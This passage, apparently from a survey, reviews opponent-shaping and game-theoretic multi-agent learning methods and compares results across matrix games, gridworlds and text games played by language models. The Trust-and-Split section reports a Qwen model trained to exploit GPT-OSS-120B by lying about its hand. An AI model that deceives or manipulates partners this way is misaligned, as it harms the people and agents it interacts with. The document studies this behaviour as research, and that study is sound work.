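They then trained new COALA-PG agents in CleanUp-lite, a two-player gridworld. Players collect apples, which grow faster when someone spends time cleaning a river, and can temporarily freeze each other with a beam. The agents scored higher than those trained with earlier methods, shared the cleaning more fairly and used the beam less. This is good evidence that the method works in a game where cooperation takes many coordinated steps, though only with two players.

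A simpler method may be enough in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning with networks that have memory of the whole episode. Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without being told which it faced. The agents learned to work out their partner's strategy during play and adapt to it. Because they adapted, they could be extorted, and mutual extortion again led to cooperation.

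Agents defected when the researchers removed the fixed strategies or revealed who the partner was. With either change, the agents no longer needed to infer their partner's strategy. Weis and colleagues call the method a scalable path to cooperation, but they tested it only in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Shaper in the matrix and on the grid

Shaper, by Khan and colleagues, uses one network whose memory lasts through all the episodes it plays with a partner. M-FOS splits this work between two networks, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) identifies this split as an obstacle to scaling. Good Shepherd (GS) uses one network without memory. Khan and colleagues trained all three with evolution strategies, which try random variations of a network and move towards those that score well.

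The gridworld here is the token-collecting version of the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell below, the first number is the shaping agent's reward and the second is its naive partner's. Rewards are per episode in the gridworld and per round in the matrix game, where mutual defection gives each player −2.

| Shaping agent | Matrix game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.44, 21.49 |
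| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| GS | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.56, 5.56 |

In the matrix game, Shaper's partner earns −2.8, although always defecting would guarantee it at least −2. The partner fares worse than a victim of zero-determinant extortion, who gains something over mutual defection whenever the extorter does. Shaper must be exploiting how its partner learns, because a partner that had learned its best reply would earn at least −2.

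In the gridworld, by contrast, Shaper and its partner earn almost the same, and M-FOS and GS earn much less than the naive learners they are shaping. With all three methods, both players still earn far more than the 5.56 from mutual defection. The ability to escape mutual defection therefore carried over to the gridworld, but the extortion did not.

Shaper gets this result partly by removing the Defect tokens in early episodes, which no player can do in a matrix game. The partner then earns some reward while holding a cooperative mix of tokens, and learns to collect that mix in future. By the end, Cooperate tokens make up about 60% of the partner's inventory and 40% of Shaper's, compared with about 10% for two naive learners. This strategy differs from the one in the matrix game because it works by limiting the partner's choices.

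An experienced agent could also stop a beginner from learning by getting to everything first. To check for this, the researchers trained new naive learners against an experienced naive learner. The new learners still learned, but the pair earned only 6.33 and 6.96, so experience alone does not explain Shaper's result.

The choice of optimiser mattered at least as much as the choice of method. M-FOS earned 7.42 in the gridworld when trained with PPO, less than half its score with evolution strategies. A researcher who had tried only PPO might have concluded that M-FOS does not work on grids.

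The value of memory also depended on the game. In matching pennies with episodes of two rounds, Shaper earned 0.5 a round when it kept its memory between episodes and nothing when the researchers wiped it. With episodes of 100 rounds, it earned 0.5 either way, because it could learn enough about its partner within one long episode.

Khan and colleagues also paired the trained agents with one another in the gridworld. Each number is the reward to the agent named at the start of its row.

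| | With Shaper | With GS | With M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 16.48 | 28.61 | 7.32 |
| GS | 20.23 | 0 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS | 5.08 | 1.35 | 16.25 |

They take this as evidence that Shaper is more robust than the others, and it does have the highest average with unfamiliar methods, at about 18. But that average depends heavily on the 28.61 it earns with GS. Two Shaper agents earn about 16 each, as do two M-FOS agents, but when Shaper plays M-FOS, Shaper earns only 7.32 and M-FOS 5.08, close to what two naive learners get. Neither had trained with other shaping agents, and their ability to shape naive learners helped little in this pairing.

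### The Coin Game and its flaw

Before Shaper, the usual test of whether shaping works beyond matrix games was the Coin Game. Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid (3 by 3 in Lu and colleagues' version) where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. If both players pick up coins of either colour, they average zero points.

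The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma with navigation, and a player who wants to retaliate has to know what its partner did. Khan and colleagues found that the player often needs no memory for this, because it can see from the current state that its partner has defected. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, the players almost always went for the same coin and a new one appeared beneath them. The chance of both players and the coin starting on one square is only 0.12%.

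| Shaping agent | Its own reward | Naive partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| GS | 5.44 | −4.17 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 |
| M-FOS | 3.13 | 2.27 |
| None (two naive learners) | 0.47 | 0.26 |

In the Coin Game, GS, which has no memory, scores at least as well as Shaper, which has a lot. Another flaw is that a skilled agent can collect every coin before a beginner reaches any, which prevents the beginner from learning. Giving players a view centred on themselves reduced this problem. Success in the Coin Game, long the main test beyond matrix games, is therefore weak evidence that a shaping method can handle hidden information or long plans.

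### Do matrix games predict the ranking?

A matrix game could still help researchers choose between methods, even if agents behave differently on a grid. In the broadest comparison, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in four matrix games and the Coin Game. The table leaves out matching pennies and shows the five methods that played all of these games. In each game, scores run from 0 for the worst of all the entrants to 1 for the best.

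| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 0.631 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 |
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.680 |
| Naive learner | 0.150 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.302 |
| Reciprocator | 0.159 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

DUOS is Lee and colleagues' own method, and Reciprocator shapes partners through rewards tied to their returns. The methods rank in almost the same order in the stag hunt as in the Coin Game, with only Shaper and M-FOS swapped. The order is nearly reversed in Chicken, where each player swerves or drives straight and both score nothing if they crash. Shaper and M-FOS had learned to drive straight, and DUOS didn't yield, so they kept crashing. Five methods and one flawed gridworld are too few to establish a rule, but the method that scored best in Chicken scored worst in the Coin Game.

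DUOS also shows how shaping can disappear on a grid. It learns an update rule, a network that adjusts the agent's policy after each match based on the agent's own experience. In the prisoner's dilemma, this led a naive partner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds by the end, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the partner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so the shaping came from the changes in DUOS's policy.

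For the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues trained a variant that could weaken or reverse ordinary learning steps depending on the situation, but not strengthen them. It ended up multiplying the steps by about 1 in every situation, which is ordinary learning. They think this form of rule was too limited to allow shaping.

They also tried to reproduce each rival method's results before including it. Shaper fell slightly short of its published results in the prisoner's dilemma, and M-FOS did better in the Coin Game than Lu and colleagues had reported. Advantage Alignment failed the checks, so they excluded it.

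### Advantage Alignment

Juan Duque and colleagues introduced Advantage Alignment in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). It replaces LOLA's derivatives with a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average from the same state. Ordinary learning makes an action more likely if its advantage to the agent, *A*₁(*t*), is positive. Advantage Alignment uses this quantity instead:

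*A*₁(*t*) + βγ × *A*₂(*t*) × *S*(*t*), where *S*(*t*) = Σ γ^(*t*−*k*) *A*₁(*k*) over all earlier steps *k*

*A*₂(*t*) is the advantage of the current play to the partner. *S*(*t*) sums the agent's own past advantages, weighting recent ones most, so it measures how well the agent has been doing. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. β sets the strength of the extra term, and when it is zero the formula reduces to ordinary learning.

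Suppose cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the partner 1, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| How things have gone, *S* | Calculation | Effect on cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Well (2) | −1 + 0.9 × 1 × 2 = 0.8 | More likely |
| Neutral (0) | −1 + 0 = −1 | Less likely |
| Badly (−2) | −1 − 0.9 × 1 × 2 = −2.8 | Much less likely |

The agent learns to help its partner when things have gone well and to hurt it when they have gone badly, which is close to tit-for-tat. The formula never mentions cooperation or defection, so it can be used in games where no single action counts as either. With more players, the formula adds one such product for each of the others, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out. The agent needs the other players' advantages only during training.

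Duque and colleagues tested the method in Commons Harvest Open, a Melting Pot game in which seven agents share six apple bushes. Five copies of their agent faced two exploiters and earned an average normalised score of 1.63 each, significantly more than any baseline. Following the rules of a Melting Pot contest, they trained ten agents and evaluated the best one 100 times, so the score reflects a good training run rather than a typical one.

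### Three dilemmas for language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, took Advantage Alignment into games played in text. They chose it over LOLA because LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is impractical for a language model. They trained new agents for each of three ten-round games:

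- The prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B and no mention of the game's name, so that models could not simply repeat what they had read about it.
- Split No-Comm, in which two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player claims a number of each item. If the claims exceed the supply, the players share it in proportion to their claims.
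- Trust-and-Split, in which the players divide ten coins after exchanging messages. Each gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other.

In Trust-and-Split, two honest players who give every coin to the winning hand average 50 a round. If both always claim all the coins, they get five each and average 27.5.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families play greedily in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they often described their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins. Advantage Alignment did much better with Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows average rewards per round, with the first-named player's reward first.

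| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperate with each other and lose only the first round to a player who always defects. A defector gains little from meeting such an agent and would earn more by cooperating with it.

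Piche and colleagues also told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. This is the closest their study comes to reusing a strategy from the matrix game. The instructions worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, so being told the right strategy was apparently not enough for the model to carry it out.

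A harder test is to train an opponent specifically to beat a fixed agent. In Trust-and-Split, a Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, after about 50 training steps. It sometimes did this by claiming that it had the winning hand because scissors beat rock. Another learner found a similar weakness in GPT-5 nano, though the researchers ran that test only once. Learners trained against the Advantage Alignment agents ended up cooperating instead. This result is better evidence of robustness than play against fixed defectors, but a stronger attacker might still find a weakness.

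Training was also unreliable. Piche and colleagues report that two of the eight runs turned greedy, although the number differs slightly between games. In Trust-and-Split, the average across all eight runs was 41.6 out of a possible 50, but two runs ended at the greedy payoff, so the other six averaged about 46. When they trained a different model, Olmo 3 7B, with the same settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

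### What the prisoner's dilemma could not reveal

Piche and colleagues made two main additions to Advantage Alignment. The first is a buffer of the agent's earlier versions, which serve as opponents in about half of the training games. The second is a group baseline, which compares each game with others that had the same random set-up, so that an agent doesn't get credit for a favourable one. The researchers removed each addition in turn and trained three agents per game.

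| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 111.38 ± 16.98 | 41.34 ± 8.12 |
| No buffer | 2.84 ± 0.14 | 82.72 ± 0.17 | 42.12 ± 0.45 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 ± 0.10 | 108.27 ± 17.30 | 26.96 ± 0.96 |
| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 83.45 ± 2.77 | 29.04 ± 0.92 |

The alignment term is essential in all three games, and an experiment in the prisoner's dilemma alone would have shown this. However, that experiment would have been misleading about the buffer and the group baseline. Removing the buffer reduces performance by only 0.12 in the prisoner's dilemma, which is within the spread of the results, but it causes complete collapse to greedy play in Split No-Comm. Removing the group baseline makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma but ruins performance in Trust-and-Split.

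The group baseline could not have mattered in the prisoner's dilemma, because that game has no random set-up. Every game belongs to the same group, so the baseline is the batch average. In Trust-and-Split, private hands and free-form messages make rewards much noisier, and without the group baseline the agents barely improve on the untrained model.

The effect of the buffer is harder to explain. Piche and colleagues suggest that its older opponents keep training varied and stop the agent from adapting only to its latest self. But agents do just as well without the buffer in Trust-and-Split, the more complicated game, so whether a part is needed doesn't simply depend on how complex the game is.

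Each version had only three runs, and about a quarter of runs fail anyway, so the small differences in the table could easily be noise. The Split No-Comm result is probably real, because all three runs turned greedy, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 64 if the buffer made no difference.

The best strength for the alignment term, β, also differed between games. The researchers chose the smallest value they found that reliably prevented greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. If β is too high, the alignment term can outweigh the agent's own reward, and agents can increase the term by making their own advantages negative. Settings tuned in the matrix game would probably have failed in the larger games, even though the central idea works in all three.

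### Shaping as exploitation

One objection to opponent shaping is that it teaches agents to manipulate others. *Intelligent Interaction at Scale* (Willi, 2026), a thesis that includes the work on Shaper, describes the purpose of opponent shaping as reaching outcomes that benefit either everyone or the shaper alone. Shaper's partner ended up worse off than under mutual defection in the matrix game, and lost 3.35 points an episode in the Coin Game. Piche and colleagues cite work in which language models also steered opponents into exploitable positions in repeated matrix games.

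In their ethics statement, Khan and colleagues acknowledge the danger but reply that shaping tends to produce better outcomes for both players than naive learning does, and that researchers need to understand it to prevent misuse. Their gridworld prisoner's dilemma supports the first claim, since both players earned about four times as much as two naive learners did. The paper's Coin Game results contradict it. The effect on the partner depends on the game, so a good outcome in one game is weak evidence of a good outcome in another.

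Meulemans and colleagues offer a different defence, that extortion turns into cooperation when both sides can shape. They also found that naive learners in CleanUp-lite did more than their share of the cleaning but still earned more with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by other methods. But the first point doesn't help a partner who can't shape back. It also relies on training in a mixed group, and Khan and colleagues' cross-play results show that two different kinds of shaper can still do badly together.

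Advantage Alignment is a partial answer, because it aims for reciprocity and its agents taught greedy learners to cooperate. But in Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agents still took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 while their partners earned 37.1. Those cooperators would have averaged 49.9 with one another, so an agent that is hard to exploit can still leave a trusting partner worse off.

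## Turning a large game into a small one to reuse its strategies

Researchers who study opponent shaping nearly always retrain their agents when they move to a larger game. Another approach is to keep the strategy from the matrix game and redescribe the large game so that the strategy fits. Each action then stands for a whole policy, such as collecting apples peacefully, and a player picks a policy the way it would pick a row of a payoff table. The strategic reasoning can carry over almost unchanged, but someone still has to train or design the policies.

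### Payoff tables from trained policies

Leibo and colleagues used this idea to test whether a gridworld is a social dilemma. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train agents in versions of the game that encourage different behaviour. In Gathering, agents that train with plentiful apples rarely fire their beams at each other. They fire often if apples are scarce and a hit removes the rival for a long time.
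2. Put the peaceful policies in a cooperative set and the aggressive ones in a defecting set.
3. Draw policies from the two sets, play every combination against each other, and average the rewards over many draws. This gives a 2 by 2 payoff table.
4. Check whether the table meets the conditions for a dilemma.

They repeated this for many settings of each game. When Gathering was a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Greed is present because a player who removes its rival gets all the apples. Fear is present because a peaceful player facing an aggressor never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players each get some by taking turns removing each other. In Wolfpack, different settings produced the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the stag hunt.

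The table doesn't show how hard each behaviour is to learn. When the researchers gave agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that defecting in Gathering takes more skill because an agent has to hit a moving rival, while a peaceful apple collector can almost ignore the other player. In Wolfpack, hunting together is the harder behaviour.

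Sorting policies into two sets also hides differences within each set. Some wolves learned to meet first and then hunt together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner. Both count as cooperating, but a wolf that waits might do badly with one that expects to meet first. Moderately aggressive policies may belong to neither set. The peaceful agents in Gathering learned in an environment where fighting was hardly worthwhile, so they had little reason to learn to retaliate, and the table has no row for a retaliatory strategy such as tit-for-tat.

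### Tit-for-tat with trained policies

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) presents a strategy that could fill that row, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). It plays one long game with an unfamiliar partner, so it has to retaliate and forgive within that game.

It needs two policies, which both come from self-play. Agents that train on their own rewards learn to defect, and agents that train on the sum of both players' rewards learn to cooperate. During the game, amTFT works like this:

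1. Follow the cooperative policy, and compare the partner's action with the one that policy would have chosen in the partner's place.
2. If they differ, simulate the game many times from each of the two actions, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is its gain from deviating.
3. Add this gain to a running account.
4. When the account passes a threshold, play the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than α times the account, where α is greater than 1. Then clear the account and cooperate again.

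Suppose the account stands at 3 points, α is 2, and each step of mutual defection gives the partner 0.1 points less than cooperation would. The agent then has to defect for just over 60 steps.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever amTFT does, provided it would lose more if cooperation ended for good than it could gain from any single deviation. The proof assumes the policies and the estimated gains are exact. It also assumes any cooperative policy works equally well with any other, which might not hold for the wolves because they have two ways of hunting.

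They tested amTFT in Coins, a version of the Coin Game on a 5 by 5 board. Each number below is the row strategy's average total reward.

| | With a cooperator | With a defector | With amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

The four cells for cooperators and defectors form a prisoner's dilemma by the test that Leibo and colleagues use. amTFT changes the partner's incentives so that cooperating earns 65 and defecting earns 32 (last column). But it protects its user only partly. It loses 14 points against a defector, whereas another defector would earn 2, and its partner can cheat again after every punishment.

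Measuring gains rather than actions was essential. The researchers also tried a grim strategy, which defects forever once its partner does anything the cooperative policy would not have done. It earned 109 against an unconditional cooperator, as much as a pure defector does. A grid has many equally good routes to a coin, and the grim strategy defected in response to harmless differences in route. This problem would not arise in a matrix game, where cooperation is a single action.

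In a harder test, the researchers trained a new selfish learner against a fixed amTFT agent. The learner learned to cooperate, while those paired with a pure cooperator or a pure defector learned to take every coin. This is better evidence of robustness than the tournament, because the learner could have found ways of cheating that nobody had planned for.

The evidence from their second game is less clear. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, agents play the video game Pong from raw pixels. A player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so cooperating means hitting the ball gently back and forth. In the paper's summary table, a partner gains 2.5 points by cooperating with amTFT rather than defecting, but in the full tournament table the partner gets −4 either way. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017)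 retested the same trained policies and found a gain of 2.6, so the summary table is probably right.

### Judging a partner by results

Peysakhovich and Lerer also developed a simpler strategy for games in which an agent cannot see what its partner does. The agent tracks only its own rewards. Simulated games give its expected total reward at each point with a cooperative partner and with a defecting one, and the agent sets a threshold slightly below the cooperative total. It cooperates while its actual total is above the threshold and defects while the total is below.

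They tested it in Fishery, where two players live on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1 point and turn into mature fish, worth 3, as they swim across. A cooperative player leaves the young ones for its partner but cannot see whether the partner does the same. The strategy cooperated with cooperators and kept defectors from fully exploiting it.

It also did well in the Pong dilemma until the researchers made the penalties random. In the risky version, a player who concedes a point has a one in ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average penalty is still 2. In the table, "safety" is the agent's score against a defector minus a defector's score against another defector, and "incentive" is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the agent than by defecting.

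| Strategy | Safety, ordinary game | Incentive, ordinary game | Safety, risky game | Incentive, risky game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −18.4 | −12.3 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| amTFT | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| Rewards only | −4.6 | 3.3 | −12.2 | −5.7 |

If a partner scores five times in the risky game, there is still a 59% chance that the agent loses nothing. The agent keeps cooperating until it sees a loss, so the partner benefits from cheating. The strategy's guarantee covers only the long run, and these games lasted 1,000 steps. The guarantee also requires average rewards to settle at a level that does not depend on how the game began, so it doesn't apply to games where early mistakes can't be undone. amTFT estimates the expected effect of a partner's action when the partner takes it, so luck matters much less. But it needs to see the action and simulate its consequences, which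 takes far more computation.

### Choosing among a few experts

Both of these strategies switch between two policies by a fixed rule. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) presents a method, mega, that instead gives the agent a longer list of strategies, called experts, and lets it learn which one works best. Mega is for two players who repeat the same Markov game over many rounds.

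In one test game, two players share a limited electricity supply over a day. Player 2's most valuable task, worth 22.2, is possible only if player 1 puts off a task of its own. Player 1's most valuable task, worth 20.2, is possible only if player 2 gives up one worth 5.7. Learning algorithms that ignored earlier rounds completed neither of these tasks, because they could not represent that a favour today could be repaid tomorrow. But an agent that tracks both earlier rounds and the day's 2,033 situations has far too many strategies to try.

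Crandall's method reduces these strategies to at most 13 experts:

- up to five leaders, which each aim for a particular division of the gains and punish a partner who harms them by deviating from it;
- up to five followers, which each accept one of those divisions unconditionally;
- a learner that models the partner's habits and plays the best reply;
- a maximin strategy, which secures the best guaranteed payoff;
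- a strategy called Bouncer, which tries to keep the two players' payoffs equal.

The agent picks one expert at the start of each round and then sees the reward for that round. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, the standard model of learning which of several slot machines pays best.

The reduction preserves three properties of the original game. The guaranteed payoff stays the same, because the maximin strategy is on the list. With enough exploration, the list also includes a best reply to any partner who follows a fixed rule based only on the current situation. Each leader is one side of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The reduction may lose other equilibria and the best replies to partners who remember earlier rounds.

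An agent can still choose badly from a list with these properties. Crandall tested two bandit algorithms, S++ and Exp3, with the same experts. The figures are average payoffs per round over 500 rounds against all the algorithms in the test, including counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method from poker.

| Algorithm | Electricity game | Prisoner's dilemma with movement | Block-sharing game |
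|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by S++ | 24.43 | 11.90 | 23.21 |
| Experts chosen by Exp3 | 19.35 | 9.63 | 17.68 |
| CFR | 21.19 | 9.75 | 20.83 |

With S++, the method scored highest in all three games, but with Exp3 it scored below CFR in all three. Exp3 was still trying the experts almost equally often after hundreds of rounds. Even with S++, the method trailed CFR for the first 50 rounds.

The choice of opponents also favoured Crandall's method. Five of the ten algorithms in the results table are experts on the method's list or close equivalents, so it already included suitable replies to them. The method also requires the rules and rewards in advance and a record of the partner's every action, which excludes most of the gridworlds discussed so far.

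### Adding policies automatically

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which extend the list automatically. PSRO is the Double Oracle algorithm with whole policies in place of actions. It uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best replies. The loop is:

1. Start with one policy per player, usually random play.
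2. Simulate every combination of policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve the table, which gives each player a probability for each of its policies.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
5. Add the new policies to the table and repeat from step 2.

Imagine running this in a game like Running With Scissors, starting with a policy that collects rock. Training against it produces one that collects paper, and training against paper produces one that collects scissors. Suppose simulations then give these average payoffs to the row policy:

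| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Paper | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Scissors | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The margins are uneven because some policies find their tiles faster than others. The solution is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. Each of the three policies earns exactly zero against this mixture.

PSRO now trains a fourth policy against opponents drawn in those proportions. Suppose it learns to take tiles before its opponent can reach them, and earns 0.3 against rock, 0.2 against paper and 0.1 against scissors. Its average is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the old mixture was exploitable. The fourth policy beats all three others, so the next mixture contains only that policy, and PSRO trains the fifth policy against it. If training had found no policy that averaged more than zero, the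 loop would have stopped and the researchers would have treated the old mixture as an equilibrium.

Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are special cases that differ in step 3. Putting all the weight on the opponent's current policy gives independent learning, weighting all earlier policies equally gives fictitious play, and using an equilibrium gives Double Oracle. Lanctot and colleagues warn that replies to a single equilibrium can overfit to it, so they give every policy some minimum probability.

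### Agents that fit only their training partners

The same researchers used cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs, to measure how much agents depend on the partner they trained with. They call the proportional loss of score in these pairings "joint policy correlation".

The test game was laser tag, in which two agents with a limited view earn a point each time they tag the other. The researchers tested deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH), a faster approximation of PSRO that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel. Scores are the two players' combined points per episode, and the brackets show how much lower they are than scores with training partners.

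| Map | Independent, own partner | Independent, stranger | DCH, own partner | DCH, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.44 | 20.03 (−34%) | 28.20 | 26.63 (−6%) |
| Medium | 23.06 | 9.06 (−61%) | 27.00 | 23.45 (−13%) |
| Large | 20.15 | 5.71 (−72%) | 18.72 | 15.90 (−15%) |

(The published losses for the medium map, 62.5% and 8.2%, do not match the published scores, so the table gives recalculated ones.)

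Independent learners lose about a third of their score on the small map, where they can see almost everything, and almost three-quarters on the large one. Testing them only on the small map would have badly underestimated the problem. DCH removes most of the loss on every map. Its agents train against a mixture of policies, so they cannot rely on one partner's habits.

This protection lowers scores in games that don't need it. In a version of Gathering without tagging and in a navigation game, independent learners lost at most about 2% with strangers. DCH agents scored lower than independent learners in both games, by 6% and 14% with strangers. The experiment is also weak evidence about hostile opponents, because every stranger was trained by the same method.

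The researchers also tested a different kind of opponent in Leduc poker, a set of fixed programs. PSRO and DCH won more against these programs than neural fictitious self-play, a method designed to find an equilibrium, but neural fictitious self-play was less exploitable. As in repeated rock-paper-scissors, which player is better depends on how robustness is measured.

### One network for a whole population

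PSRO usually trains each new policy from scratch, so each one must relearn how to move and recognise objects. Neural population learning (NeuPL) stores all the policies in one network and uses a short list of numbers to select which one to play. New policies can then reuse skills that earlier ones learned. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) extends NeuPL from two-player zero-sum games to general-sum games with any number of players. This version computes a coarse correlated equilibrium of the payoff table.

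When policies share a network, training one can change another. If player 1 always goes left and player 2 trains only against that, player 2's behaviour after a move to the right is arbitrary and may shift whenever the network learns something else. Later policies would then be training against opponents that keep changing. Liu and colleagues therefore freeze a copy of the network during each round of training and train the shared network to keep imitating the copy's existing policies.

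In six small games, including two forms of poker, the remaining incentive to switch strategies could be calculated exactly. It fell towards zero at about the same rate as with exact best replies, and some populations grew to 64 policies per player. However, the method does not select among equilibria, and in the two games that were not zero-sum, it did not reach the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

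They also tested whether training with a population of partners can teach an agent to adapt. Two players controlled the front and rear legs of a simulated cheetah and shared a reward for running forwards. One trained policy for the rear legs could test its partner's ability during a run, then work with a competent partner or take over the whole body if the partner was no help. The partners came from the population it had trained with, so it was adapting to an unknown member of a known group.

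### Policies missing from the table

A weakness of all these constructions is that the table contains only the policies that someone designed or managed to train. Leaving out one policy can change the answer completely, as with the missing "well" in rock-paper-scissors.

In Coins, for example, if the table includes only cooperators and defectors, defecting is always better, so the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, which earns them 2 points each. Adding amTFT creates another equilibrium, in which each player picks amTFT 55.8% of the time, the cooperative policy 42.6% and the selfish policy 1.6%, and earns about 64 points. The exact proportions depend on differences of a point or two that may be noise, but the much higher payoff doesn't depend on them.

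This matters more for Crandall's method, whose only guarantee against missing strategies is the maximin payoff, than for Leibo and colleagues, who were describing games rather than recommending strategies. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent depends less on the table during play because it can calculate how much a partner gains from an action that neither of the agent's own policies would take.

PSRO searches for missing policies, but it can only add what its training algorithm finds. The clearest evidence of this problem comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained a population to play capture-the-flag. Two teams of two see only part of the map and earn points only when someone captures a flag. After each round, Liu and colleagues trained new agents to beat the current mixture and kept the best result from six attempts.

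After the third round, agents that started from scratch could not beat the mixture, but agents that started with the population's visual and memory skills kept finding ways to beat it until the fifth. The agents that started from scratch failed because strong opponents gave them little chance to learn. A researcher who used only ordinary training would have wrongly concluded from their failure that the population had reached equilibrium.

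By the sixth round, the skilled agents also failed to find an improvement. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the population was close to equilibrium. It is better evidence than the beginners' failure, but in both cases a more capable learner might still find an improvement.

A better training algorithm does not always help at first, either. Suppose a population in rock-paper-scissors starts with a policy that always plays rock. The exact best reply is to always play paper, which loses every round to scissors. An imperfect learner might play paper 80% of the time and rock and scissors 10% each, and would lose only 0.7 points a round to scissors on average. Liu and colleagues use a similar example to explain why their approximate method sometimes improved faster than the exact one early in training.

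In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes the new policies as programs. People can read these programs, which makes it easier to see what kind of strategy is missing. But the table still contains only the programs the model wrote.

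## Learning in small games, then testing unchanged in larger ones

PSRO trains its policies in the large game itself. A stricter test of transfer is to learn something in a small game and apply it unchanged to a larger one.

A policy learned in a small game can rarely be tested unchanged in a larger one, even when the two games are closely related. Kuhn poker has three cards, one round of betting and two actions, bet and pass. Leduc poker adds a community card, a second round and a third action. A Kuhn policy includes a probability of betting with a king, but it doesn't specify what to do with a king when the community card is a queen. Most researchers therefore transfer a fixed learning rule instead of a policy. Language models are the main exception, because they can take a payoff table of almost any size as text.

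### Learning whom to train against

*Neural Auto-Curricula* (NAC; Feng, Slumbers and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network, instead of PSRO's fixed rule, to choose opponents for each new policy. The network takes the current population's payoff table as input and outputs a probability for each policy. After a fixed number of PSRO rounds, the researchers measure the exploitability of the final mixture, adjust the network to lower it, and start again.

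Only the final exploitability counts, so the network can learn to pick opponents that are useful for later rounds even if they don't form an equilibrium now. This helps when training finds only approximate best replies. In one of the test games, a player must cover seven separate regions of a plane to avoid being exploited. PSRO stopped improving after seven rounds without reaching every region, while NAC reached essentially all of them. Feng and colleagues suggest that PSRO failed because its choice of opponents doesn't account for whether the training algorithm can learn a good reply to them.

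They trained the network on random 200 by 200 payoff matrices called Games of Skill, in which each payoff combines a difference in skill with rock-paper-scissors-like cycles. They then froze the network and tested it in other games. It beat the PSRO variants at every larger size tested. They measured exploitability against an opponent found by a short gradient search rather than the best possible opponent, so the figures are approximate, but they used the same search for every method.

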